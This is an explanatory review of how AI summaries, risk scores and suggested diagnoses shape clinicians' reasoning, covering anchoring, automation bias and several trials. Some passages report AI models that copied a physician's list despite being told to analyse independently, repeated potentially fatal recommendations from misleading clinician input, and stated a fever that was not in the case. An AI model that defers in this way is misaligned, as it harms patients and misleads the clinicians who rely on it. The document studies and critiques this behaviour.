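# How AI summaries, risk scores and suggested diagnoses shape what a doctor sees before judging a case

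## From the patient's record to what appears on the screen

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Older forms check a prescription against the patient's allergies or flag an abnormal blood test. As of 2026, hospitals also use systems that rank possible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms, estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), condense years of notes into a paragraph, or write up a consultation from a recording. Many of the newer tools use large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and write text in response to prompts. The newer tools get much of their information from the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital or clinic stores a patient's notes, results and orders.

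A clinician may read an AI summary, risk score or suggested diagnosis before looking at the patient's case, and sometimes instead of it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) contrasts current AI systems with older instruments such as laboratory analysers and heart monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret. The AI systems supply interpretations, suggested diagnoses and risk estimates, which go straight into the clinician's deliberation.

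### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a US committee's report on diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. She combines this information to form a working diagnosis, then gathers more. The working diagnosis is often a list of conditions that could explain the findings, which doctors call a differential diagnosis.

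*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes how researchers in the 1970s watched physicians and students think aloud while they dealt with standardized patients, people who play a set case. Both groups arrived at one or a few hypotheses near the start and then looked for information to confirm or refute them. The physicians stood out for the quality of their hypotheses, which suggests that anything that puts a diagnosis in a doctor's mind in the first minutes deserves attention.

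Clinicians can make some diagnoses largely by recognition, such as Lyme disease from a bull's-eye rash. When several conditions fit, they reason more slowly. They consider what they would expect to find if the patient had disease A, check for it, and then do the same for disease B. Each answer changes how likely they think each disease is, though *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that they usually judge this by rule of thumb rather than calculating it.

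A doctor stops gathering information when she judges that she knows enough. The National Academies ask only that she reduce the uncertainty enough to make good decisions about care. Stopping too soon is called premature closure. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* defines it as deciding on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the other possible causes, and lists it as a common source of error. The paper also says that choosing what to ask and what to test is part of the reasoning. A doctor who starts from someone else's selection of findings has skipped some of that work.

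### One patient in five versions

The raw case consists of the patient's own words, the examination, the images, the test results and the full notes. A pre-structured output is anything that software prepares for the clinician from this material. The software can select some findings and leave out others, compress several findings into a phrase or a single number, rank one diagnosis above another, and word the findings differently from the patient or the radiologist.

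Take an invented patient, Mrs Hall, who is 67 and has come to an emergency department short of breath. A nurse and a junior doctor have collected twelve findings. A senior doctor who has never met her is about to take over, and her screen could show any of these:

- Ranked differential diagnosis: 1. Pneumonia. 2. Heart failure. 3. Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung).
- Risk score: Sepsis risk 4 out of 10. Alert threshold 6.
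- One-line summary: 67-year-old woman with five days of breathlessness and productive cough, low-grade fever and consolidation at the right lung base, on antibiotics.
- Draft note, which software wrote from a recording of the junior doctor's consultation: Five days of breathlessness and productive cough, with right-sided chest pain on breathing in. No improvement after three days of antibiotics. Recent travel. Left calf strain. Crackles at the right lung base. Impression: pneumonia.

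The left-hand column below holds the full findings. The other columns trace what became of each one.

| Finding in the raw case | Ranked list | Risk score | One-line summary | Draft note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless for five days | absent | absent | present | present |
| Sharp pain on the right side of the chest when she breathes in | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Cough with a little yellow phlegm, also for five days | absent | absent | present | present |
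| Three days of antibiotics from her family doctor, no better | absent | absent | new wording | present |
| Nine-hour drive ten days ago | absent | absent | absent | new wording |
| Left calf sore since the drive; she thinks she pulled a muscle | absent | absent | absent | new wording |
| Left calf 3 cm bigger round than the right | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Temperature 37.9 °C | absent | inside the number | new wording | absent |
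| Heart rate 112 | absent | inside the number | absent | absent |
| Oxygen saturation 92% without extra oxygen | absent | inside the number | absent | absent |
| Crackles at the base of the right lung | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Small hazy patch at the right lung base on X-ray | absent | absent | new wording | absent |

A doctor who saw the whole column would think of pneumonia and probably also of pulmonary embolism, in this case a clot that formed in the leg during the drive and travelled to the lung. A clot would explain the calf, the pain and the fast heart rate, and it can also cause a mild fever and a hazy patch. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism among the diagnoses that clinicians need to make immediately, because delay can cause serious harm.

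The ranked list contains no findings, even if the software used all of them. It also omits the reasons for the order and how far apart the first and third diagnoses were. But it names the clot, which a tired doctor might not have considered, and in that respect it serves Mrs Hall better than the summary does. The risk score depends on three measurements and covers only sepsis, so a low score is no evidence about clots.

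The one-line summary omits seven findings, and its changes in wording are somewhat misleading. Calling the hazy patch "consolidation" adds an interpretation, because that is the usual term for lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia. "On antibiotics" omits that the antibiotics had not worked, which was some evidence against pneumonia.

Most of what people said aloud survives in the draft note. The calf measurement does not, because the junior doctor wrote it down without speaking. Mrs Hall's guess about a pulled muscle has become "calf strain", which reads like a doctor's finding. The junior doctor held the tape measure and could correct the draft in seconds. The senior doctor has no way of knowing that anything is wrong with it. (The displays are as fictional as the patient, and a good product might well have kept the calf.)

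Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a rough price for that one missing measurement. In terms of odds it runs:

new odds = old odds × (share of patients with the disease who have the finding ÷ share of patients without it who have the finding)

Suppose the rest of the case puts the chance of a clot at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a swollen calf occurs in 40% of such patients with a clot and 10% of those without one. A swollen calf then raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. These numbers are illustrative, but a doctor working from a summary that omits the swelling would stay at 10% or below, however carefully they read and reason.

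### Anchoring, framing and automation bias

Other errors arise in the reader. Anchoring is adjusting too little from the first answer or number one has seen. If the senior doctor reads "1. Pneumonia", then examines the calf herself and moves away from pneumonia less than the swelling warrants, she has anchored. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are worded, ordered or stressed, as when the same X-ray is described as showing a "hazy patch" or "consolidation". Either can lead to premature closure, and either can be caused by a colleague's remark as well as by a computer.

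Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) take from human factors research in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to notice or act on a problem because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission). To test for both errors, Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the system flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. The same alert design therefore reduced errors when the alerts were correct and increased them when they were wrong. Most of the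 students were new to such systems, so the effects may differ in size for experienced doctors.

Definitions of commission errors differ. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* limits the term to cases where clinicians follow wrong advice despite having contradictory clinical information. By that definition, a senior doctor who treats Mrs Hall for pneumonia based on the one-line summary shows no automation bias in accepting its content, because the doctor never saw the contrary evidence. One could still fault the doctor for not opening the record.

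The word "omission" therefore has two meanings. An omitted detail is relevant information in the raw case that a text leaves out, such as the calf measurement. An error of omission is a clinician's failure to act, such as not ordering a scan for clots because no alert appeared. Leaving out the measurement can lead a doctor not to order the scan, but a doctor can also read a complete record and still wait for an alert. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, so access to the raw case doesn't guarantee that a doctor will take in what it contains.

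The benefits of decision support can still outweigh these problems. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research across several fields and reported that most of it found better performance with these systems but also new errors that designers often failed to recognise. The factors they list as affecting over-reliance include workload and time pressure, the position of advice on the screen, and whether the system offers information or a recommendation.

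### Why clinicians want a shorter version

One reason to prepare the evidence for doctors is the length of the patient's record. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available to doctors at 730,968 emergency visits in one US health system. In 2006, the year the electronic record went live, the median visit had 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it had 359 notes and 58,662 words, which would take nearly four hours to read at 250 words a minute. For almost one in five visits, the notes were longer than *Moby Dick*. Part of the growth occurred because the new system started nearly empty, but the count also excludes laboratory and radiology reports and everything from other hospitals.

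An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each, including the interview, examination, tests, treatment and chart. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* reports a median of 6.82 minutes in the record per visit, most of it spent writing and about 1.05 minutes spent on review. Doctors read for longer when conditions allow. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians working through complex test cases averaged 24 minutes and 20 seconds per chart.

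Without an AI summary, a doctor usually relies on a one-minute skim, in which she does her own selecting under pressure, or on a note by a colleague who did the same, rather than on the full record. She is also constrained by memory. Sánchez cites a working-memory limit of about four chunks of information, which restricts how many competing diagnoses anyone can weigh at once.

Human notes also leave things out. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. In notes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, half the text was copied from elsewhere in the record, a third came from templates, and the residents typed or dictated only 16%. The researchers compared the copied passages in 173 residents' notes with medication records, test results and orders. They found at least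 one error in 86% of the notes, and 61% of the 521 errors were omissions. For example, one patient's plan did not mention a standing order for an antibiotic.

Only one reviewer did that checking, and notes with more copied text had no more omissions than the rest, so the figures cannot show that copying caused the omissions. They do give a sense of what colleagues were reading before AI summaries existed. They also make it harder to treat the full notes as the raw case, because whoever wrote them had already chosen what to include. An LLM that condenses Mrs Hall's chart has only what her doctors wrote or copied, and lacks anything they forgot to record.

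In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers that 2,203 US hospitals gave between April and October 2025, and found that 81% used AI of some kind. The most common use, at 73%, was the ambient scribe, which *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes as a tool that records the conversation, with the patient's consent, and drafts a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Hospitals also used AI to predict risks for inpatients (70%), support clinical decisions (54%) and summarise charts when patients moved between care settings (26%). A hospital can answer yes even if only some departments use a tool, so these percentages do not measure how often a given doctor encounters one.

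In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which relies on physicians' own reports, 72% of respondents used AI for at least one task in their practice in January and February 2026. The headline figure of 81% also includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. 28% of physicians used AI to summarize charts, up from 12% in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

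## Ranked diagnoses shown before or after the doctor's own list

A hospital that installs software to rank diagnoses has to decide when the ranking appears. In an AI-first arrangement, the senior doctor taking over Mrs Hall's care sees "1. Pneumonia" as soon as she opens the chart. In a clinician-first arrangement, she sees it only after typing in her own list. Seeing the ranking early might bring a blood clot to mind while she can still ask about the drive and measure Mrs Hall's calf, but it might also anchor her on pneumonia. Seeing it later can't influence her first thoughts, but she may have stopped looking for other diagnoses by then.

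### From ChatGPT to a set procedure

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared 25 physicians who had access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, with 25 who did not. Both groups could also use their normal reference sources. Each physician worked through up to six written patient cases (vignettes). The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers ran it on the cases without a physician.

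The tool outscored the physicians, yet using it barely improved their scores. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting might be the problem, and that hospitals could train clinicians to write better prompts or build the prompts into the software.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote a long set of instructions for GPT-4. They tested the resulting system on 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, using the same six vignettes as the earlier trial. In a one-hour remote session, each physician completed as many cases as time allowed. For every case, they had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose up to three next steps, such as tests.

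The 27 physicians in the AI-first arm began by pasting the vignette into the system. It returned five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps, and the physicians could see this output as they wrote their answers. They could then open a synthesis that listed their diagnoses beside the AI's, with labels showing who had proposed each one and comments on the evidence for it.

The 43 physicians in the clinician-first arm began by writing a full set of answers without AI, using ordinary sources such as Google or UpToDate, a medical reference work. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The system produced its synthesis immediately, and the physicians then had to revise or confirm their answers.

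Physicians in both arms could also question the system in free text before submitting. Graders who did not know where an answer came from marked it out of 19 points, with 15 for the three diagnoses and their evidence and 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps.

### What the scores can and cannot settle

The AI-first arm scored 85% and the clinician-first arm 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues took the 75% from the clinician-first physicians' own answers, given before they saw the AI's, rather than from a separate group. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore the difference between the same physicians' first and second attempts. Nobody in the trial made a second attempt without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case again. Physicians who know that help is coming may also try less hard the first time, which would make both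 arms' gains over 75% look larger.

The article reports the score for the AI alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results section, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The abstract's figure is probably the rounded median and the results section's the mean. All three are based on 30 AI answers, five per vignette. By any of these figures, physicians using the AI did no better than the AI alone.

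The overall difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The result doesn't show that the two orders are equivalent, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for AI-first to an advantage of six or seven points.

The gap was larger on the final diagnosis and next steps, where AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), or a little over a third of a point per case on a four-point scale. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The difference in final diagnosis and next steps matters because these are what would affect a patient, but the finding is tentative. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers used a t-test, which treats every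 case as independent even though each physician completed about four. That tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

After physicians in the clinician-first arm saw the AI's list, their scores on these same four points rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the arm.) The 12 cases that got worse were 8% of the total, and all but one lost a single point. The AI-first arm has no equivalent figure because those physicians never wrote down what they thought before seeing the AI's list. Some of them may also have given up a correct diagnosis, but the trial had no way to measure this. Any hospital that shows the AI's answer first will have the same difficulty telling when the tool has misled its doctors.

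Everett and colleagues suspect that AI suggestions influence physicians more when shown first, and they cite earlier work in radiology that found such an effect. Their own scores can't confirm this, because the AI's answers were better on average than those of unaided physicians. Physicians in the AI-first arm could have scored well by anchoring heavily on its mostly correct list. To separate anchoring from good judgment, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong, as in the trials with planted errors covered in the next section. Nearly all the physicians in both arms agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

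### When the AI has already read the doctor's list

The clinician-first order also has a weakness, because the facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in. Everett and colleagues then compared the AI's output in 29 cases from each arm, covering two of the vignettes, with the lists that clinician-first physicians had written. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether two entries meant the same thing.

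When the AI had read the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had seen only the vignette. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small (48% is 14 cases and 3% is one), and the researchers came up with the comparison only after the trial. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though the AI had been explicitly told to analyse the case first.

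A physician who sees her own three diagnoses in the AI's list will probably feel reassured, but how much the match should reassure her depends on whether the AI had read her list first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI working alone names a doctor's leading diagnosis in 80% of the cases where she is right and 40% of those where she is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a match doubles the odds that she is right, which raises a 50% chance to 67%. If the AI reads her list first and those rates rise to 96% and 90%, a match raises the same 50% chance to only about 52%, though the screen would look identical.

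Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect on a larger scale. They ran 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through eight models at various reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in all. Each configuration first produced a list from the case alone. It then received the case with an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, and an instruction to do its own analysis. In another condition, the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis and included recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take, some of them harmful.

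When the model was given the expert's reasoning, its list included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. The correct diagnosis appeared more often in all 21 configurations, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain must be copying, since the text given to the model contained the answer. With the misleading list, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations.

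The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points when the clinician left out the right diagnosis, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher settings. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the bad recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. So a hospital's choice of model and reasoning setting can determine whether a second opinion catches a doctor's mistake or appears to confirm it.

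Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem by running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all configurations, this cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. They also found that prompts signalling the clinician's uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input in the three models they tried. A simpler approach would be to run the AI without the doctor's list, hide the result until she has committed to an answer, and then compare the two, so that neither list would influence the other.

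### Advice from the start of a case, or at the end

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors AI advice from the start with showing it after their own diagnosis, using 82 case reports of rare hormonal and metabolic diseases. The AI system, PULSE, combines an LLM with a search of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reconsidered them with PULSE's output ("serial" use). Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output beside the case from the start ("concurrent" use).

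Both groups did much better than unaided doctors. Without help, junior specialists put the right diagnosis first in 34.6% of cases and residents in 23.4%. With PULSE, individual doctors scored between 47.6% and 56.1% in serial use and between 45.1% and 62.2% in concurrent use. PULSE alone scored 57.3%.

Doctors in the concurrent group, who saw PULSE's advice early, diverged from it more often than those in the serial group, who saw it late. The opposite would be expected if early advice anchored doctors more strongly. The doctor was right and PULSE wrong, or the other way round, in 12.2% to 36.6% of cases in concurrent use, depending on the doctor, and in 6.1% to 14.6% in serial use. Huang and colleagues conclude that late advice pulls doctors towards the AI, while early advice leaves them more independent.

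That conclusion is slightly too strong for the evidence. Different people worked in the two groups, and half of the concurrent group were residents, so the gap may reflect who they were. The serial group also returned to a case with only one new thing to read, which encourages a doctor to change her answer to match it. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, which is another source of error. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that doctors who have committed to an answer will treat later advice with detachment. Serial use also had a clear benefit, since each of the five specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes.

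### AI Consult, which responds to what the clinician has written

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a clinician-first system with real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its current tool, AI Consult. Officers had to click a button to get feedback from an early version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically.

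Whenever an officer finishes filling in an important field of the record, such as the patient's complaint, the clinical notes or the diagnosis, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her decision.

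Penda settled on this timing by trial and error. At first it considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Now the officer fills in each field before the AI comments on it, but the AI doesn't wait for the whole visit to be recorded. An alert about the history can appear before the officer has typed a diagnosis, so the diagnosis may already reflect the AI's advice.

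WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how well this can work. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was based on a heart rate already in the record, but it led her to examine the boy again and find a sign that had not been recorded.

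#### Error rates in the first study

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The study reports the percentage reduction in each type of error and the number needed to treat, here the number of visits with AI Consult needed to avoid one error. These two figures give approximate error rates. Avoiding one error in 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points, and if that is a 16% reduction, the starting rate was about 35%.

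| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Approximate rate without AI | Approximate rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These reductions are useful, but the physicians judged written notes, and AI Consult is partly meant to get officers to write better ones. An officer who adds a missing detail after an alert may have asked the patient a new question or may only have typed an answer she already had, and the rating would improve either way. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

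Officers ignored many of the alerts. In the first month, those who could see them left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Afterwards, officers acted on more of the red alerts. They also began to avoid triggering them, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

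Korom and colleagues found no case where the advice actively caused harm. But Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, reports two deaths during the study that reviewers thought might have been prevented if the officers had followed the alerts. In one of these cases, the officer had ignored several red alerts. Sofi also reports that the median visit lasted 16.43 minutes with the tool and 13.01 without, so part of the improvement may have come from spending longer with each patient.

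#### The later trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

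The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it. The confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes no effect. A likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more AI patients, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. WEMU reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and doesn't mention the higher unadjusted rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary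 care.

The notes did improve again. The odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4%.

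Unlike the first rollout, this trial added no incentives to use the tool. The low rate of full compliance suggests that clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice can stay too close to their own answer, which is the opposite problem to anchoring. Both Kenyan studies compared AI Consult with no AI, so they don't show whether earlier advice would have worked better.

The steering described above may also affect AI Consult, because it reads the officer's own notes and diagnosis. It runs on GPT-4o, the model that lost the most accuracy in the Lopez and colleagues study when a clinician's list omitted the right answer. A model may copy less when asked to find faults in a plan than when asked for a list of diagnoses, and it would be worth measuring whether it does.

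### What a vignette has already done for the reader

The Everett trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with a GPT-4 system. A newer, more accurate model would probably raise the scores in both arms. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that a current model might also copy the physician less, which would make the clinician-first order more attractive. The participants were volunteers, and 91% were already open to using AI for complex reasoning, so their reactions may not be typical.

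A newer model would not solve the problem with the cases, which were worded more carefully than real notes often are. Goh and colleagues report that four physicians chose the six vignettes used in both trials from a collection of 105, avoiding cases that were too simple or extremely rare. They then replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away with plain descriptions, for example changing "livedo reticularis" to "purple, red, lacy rash". This made the test fairer, but it also moved the wording closer to what a doctor would see. The wording in real notes often moves toward a diagnosis instead, as when Mrs Hall's guess about a pulled muscle became "calf strain".

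Every participant therefore received a short, complete and carefully worded case. The physicians did not have to decide what to ask, notice that one calf was larger than the other, or find an old scan among hundreds of notes. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these steps had already been done and did not test them. They add that LLMs have learned from many texts in this format, which could give the AI an advantage it would not have with real patients.

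In one exchange in the trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that this wasn't in the vignette. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician could catch this easily because the vignette contained the entire case. An emergency doctor whose patient has years of earlier notes would have to search them, and would first need a reason to doubt the statement.

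Ordering a test in a vignette also costs nothing. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which LLMs recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a considerably higher projected cost. Few scoring schemes for written cases would penalise a doctor for accepting such advice. In the paper's own experiment, nine primary care physicians made plans for 200 scenarios, and the share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% with AI assistance, mostly because the physicians left out less. But an LLM had written the scenarios from those guidelines, so the text included the findings that mattered, and another LLM graded the plans.

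For the same reason, none of the vignette studies can measure omitted detail. The doctor and the AI read the same text, and the doctor saw the AI's list in addition to that text. If the text had not mentioned Mrs Hall's calf, both would have missed the clot, and the graders would have had no reason to mark them down. The studies of AI Consult come closer to practice because the officers examined real patients, but GPT-4o and the physicians who rated the visits still worked only from what the officer had typed.

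## When the suggested diagnosis is wrong

A doctor who accepts a correct suggestion without thinking will write down the same diagnosis as one who checks it carefully, so the difference between them shows only when the suggestion is wrong. Good software makes few mistakes, so researchers who study this usually add some deliberately and see how clinicians respond.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

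*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. Each worked through six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. One randomly chosen group received sound advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with a deliberate error in three of them. According to the copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

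Physicians offered flawed advice on three of six cases scored an average of 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning across all six than physicians offered sound advice on every case (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7), according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss on them was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

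The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. Suppose physicians would have scored 75% alone, 85% with good advice and 71% with bad advice. Ten of the 14 points would then be the benefit of good advice, and only four would be harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided baseline, so at least some of the harm is real.

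The trial is also weak evidence about training because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Bad advice still influenced physicians who took the course, but the course may have made them less vulnerable to it.

Wrong advice from a person can also mislead a doctor. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. If the junior doctor had said that Mrs Hall had pneumonia, that might have misled the senior doctor as much as a ranked list. But a hospital can install the same software on every ward, so the same mistake can reach many doctors at once.

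### A traffic light beside the advice

The same research group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors, this time for all participants. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw a nudge, a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

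According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry of the same title, the nudge had two parts. At the top of the advice panel, a figure showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation came with a confidence rating and a traffic light. To set the light, the researchers asked three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation, and averaged the ratings. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gave a red light, 100% confidence from all three models gave green, and anything else gave orange.

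Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging, but it combines the flawed and sound cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge helped doctors reject wrong advice without making them doubt correct advice. The overall gain would be about the same if scores rose 15 points on the flawed cases and didn't change on the sound ones, or if they rose 20 points on the flawed cases and fell 5 on the sound ones.

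In a hospital where one recommendation in ten was wrong, instead of one in two, the first pattern would raise average scores by 1.5 points and the second would lower them by 2.5. A hospital would therefore need separate results for right and wrong advice before adopting the traffic light.

The trial may also have made errors easier for the light to flag than they would be in practice. GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. It may well detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but it could assign high confidence to a mistake of its own. The other two models offer some protection against this, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

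### Wrong suggestions with the image in view

A doctor judging a vignette has only a few paragraphs of text to check a suggestion against, while a radiologist has the mammogram itself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing the image was enough to protect radiologists from wrong suggestions. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

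Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so looking only at those cases would hide most of the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most of the images wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, also found much less automation bias among the residents with more training, but it used written descriptions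 instead of images.

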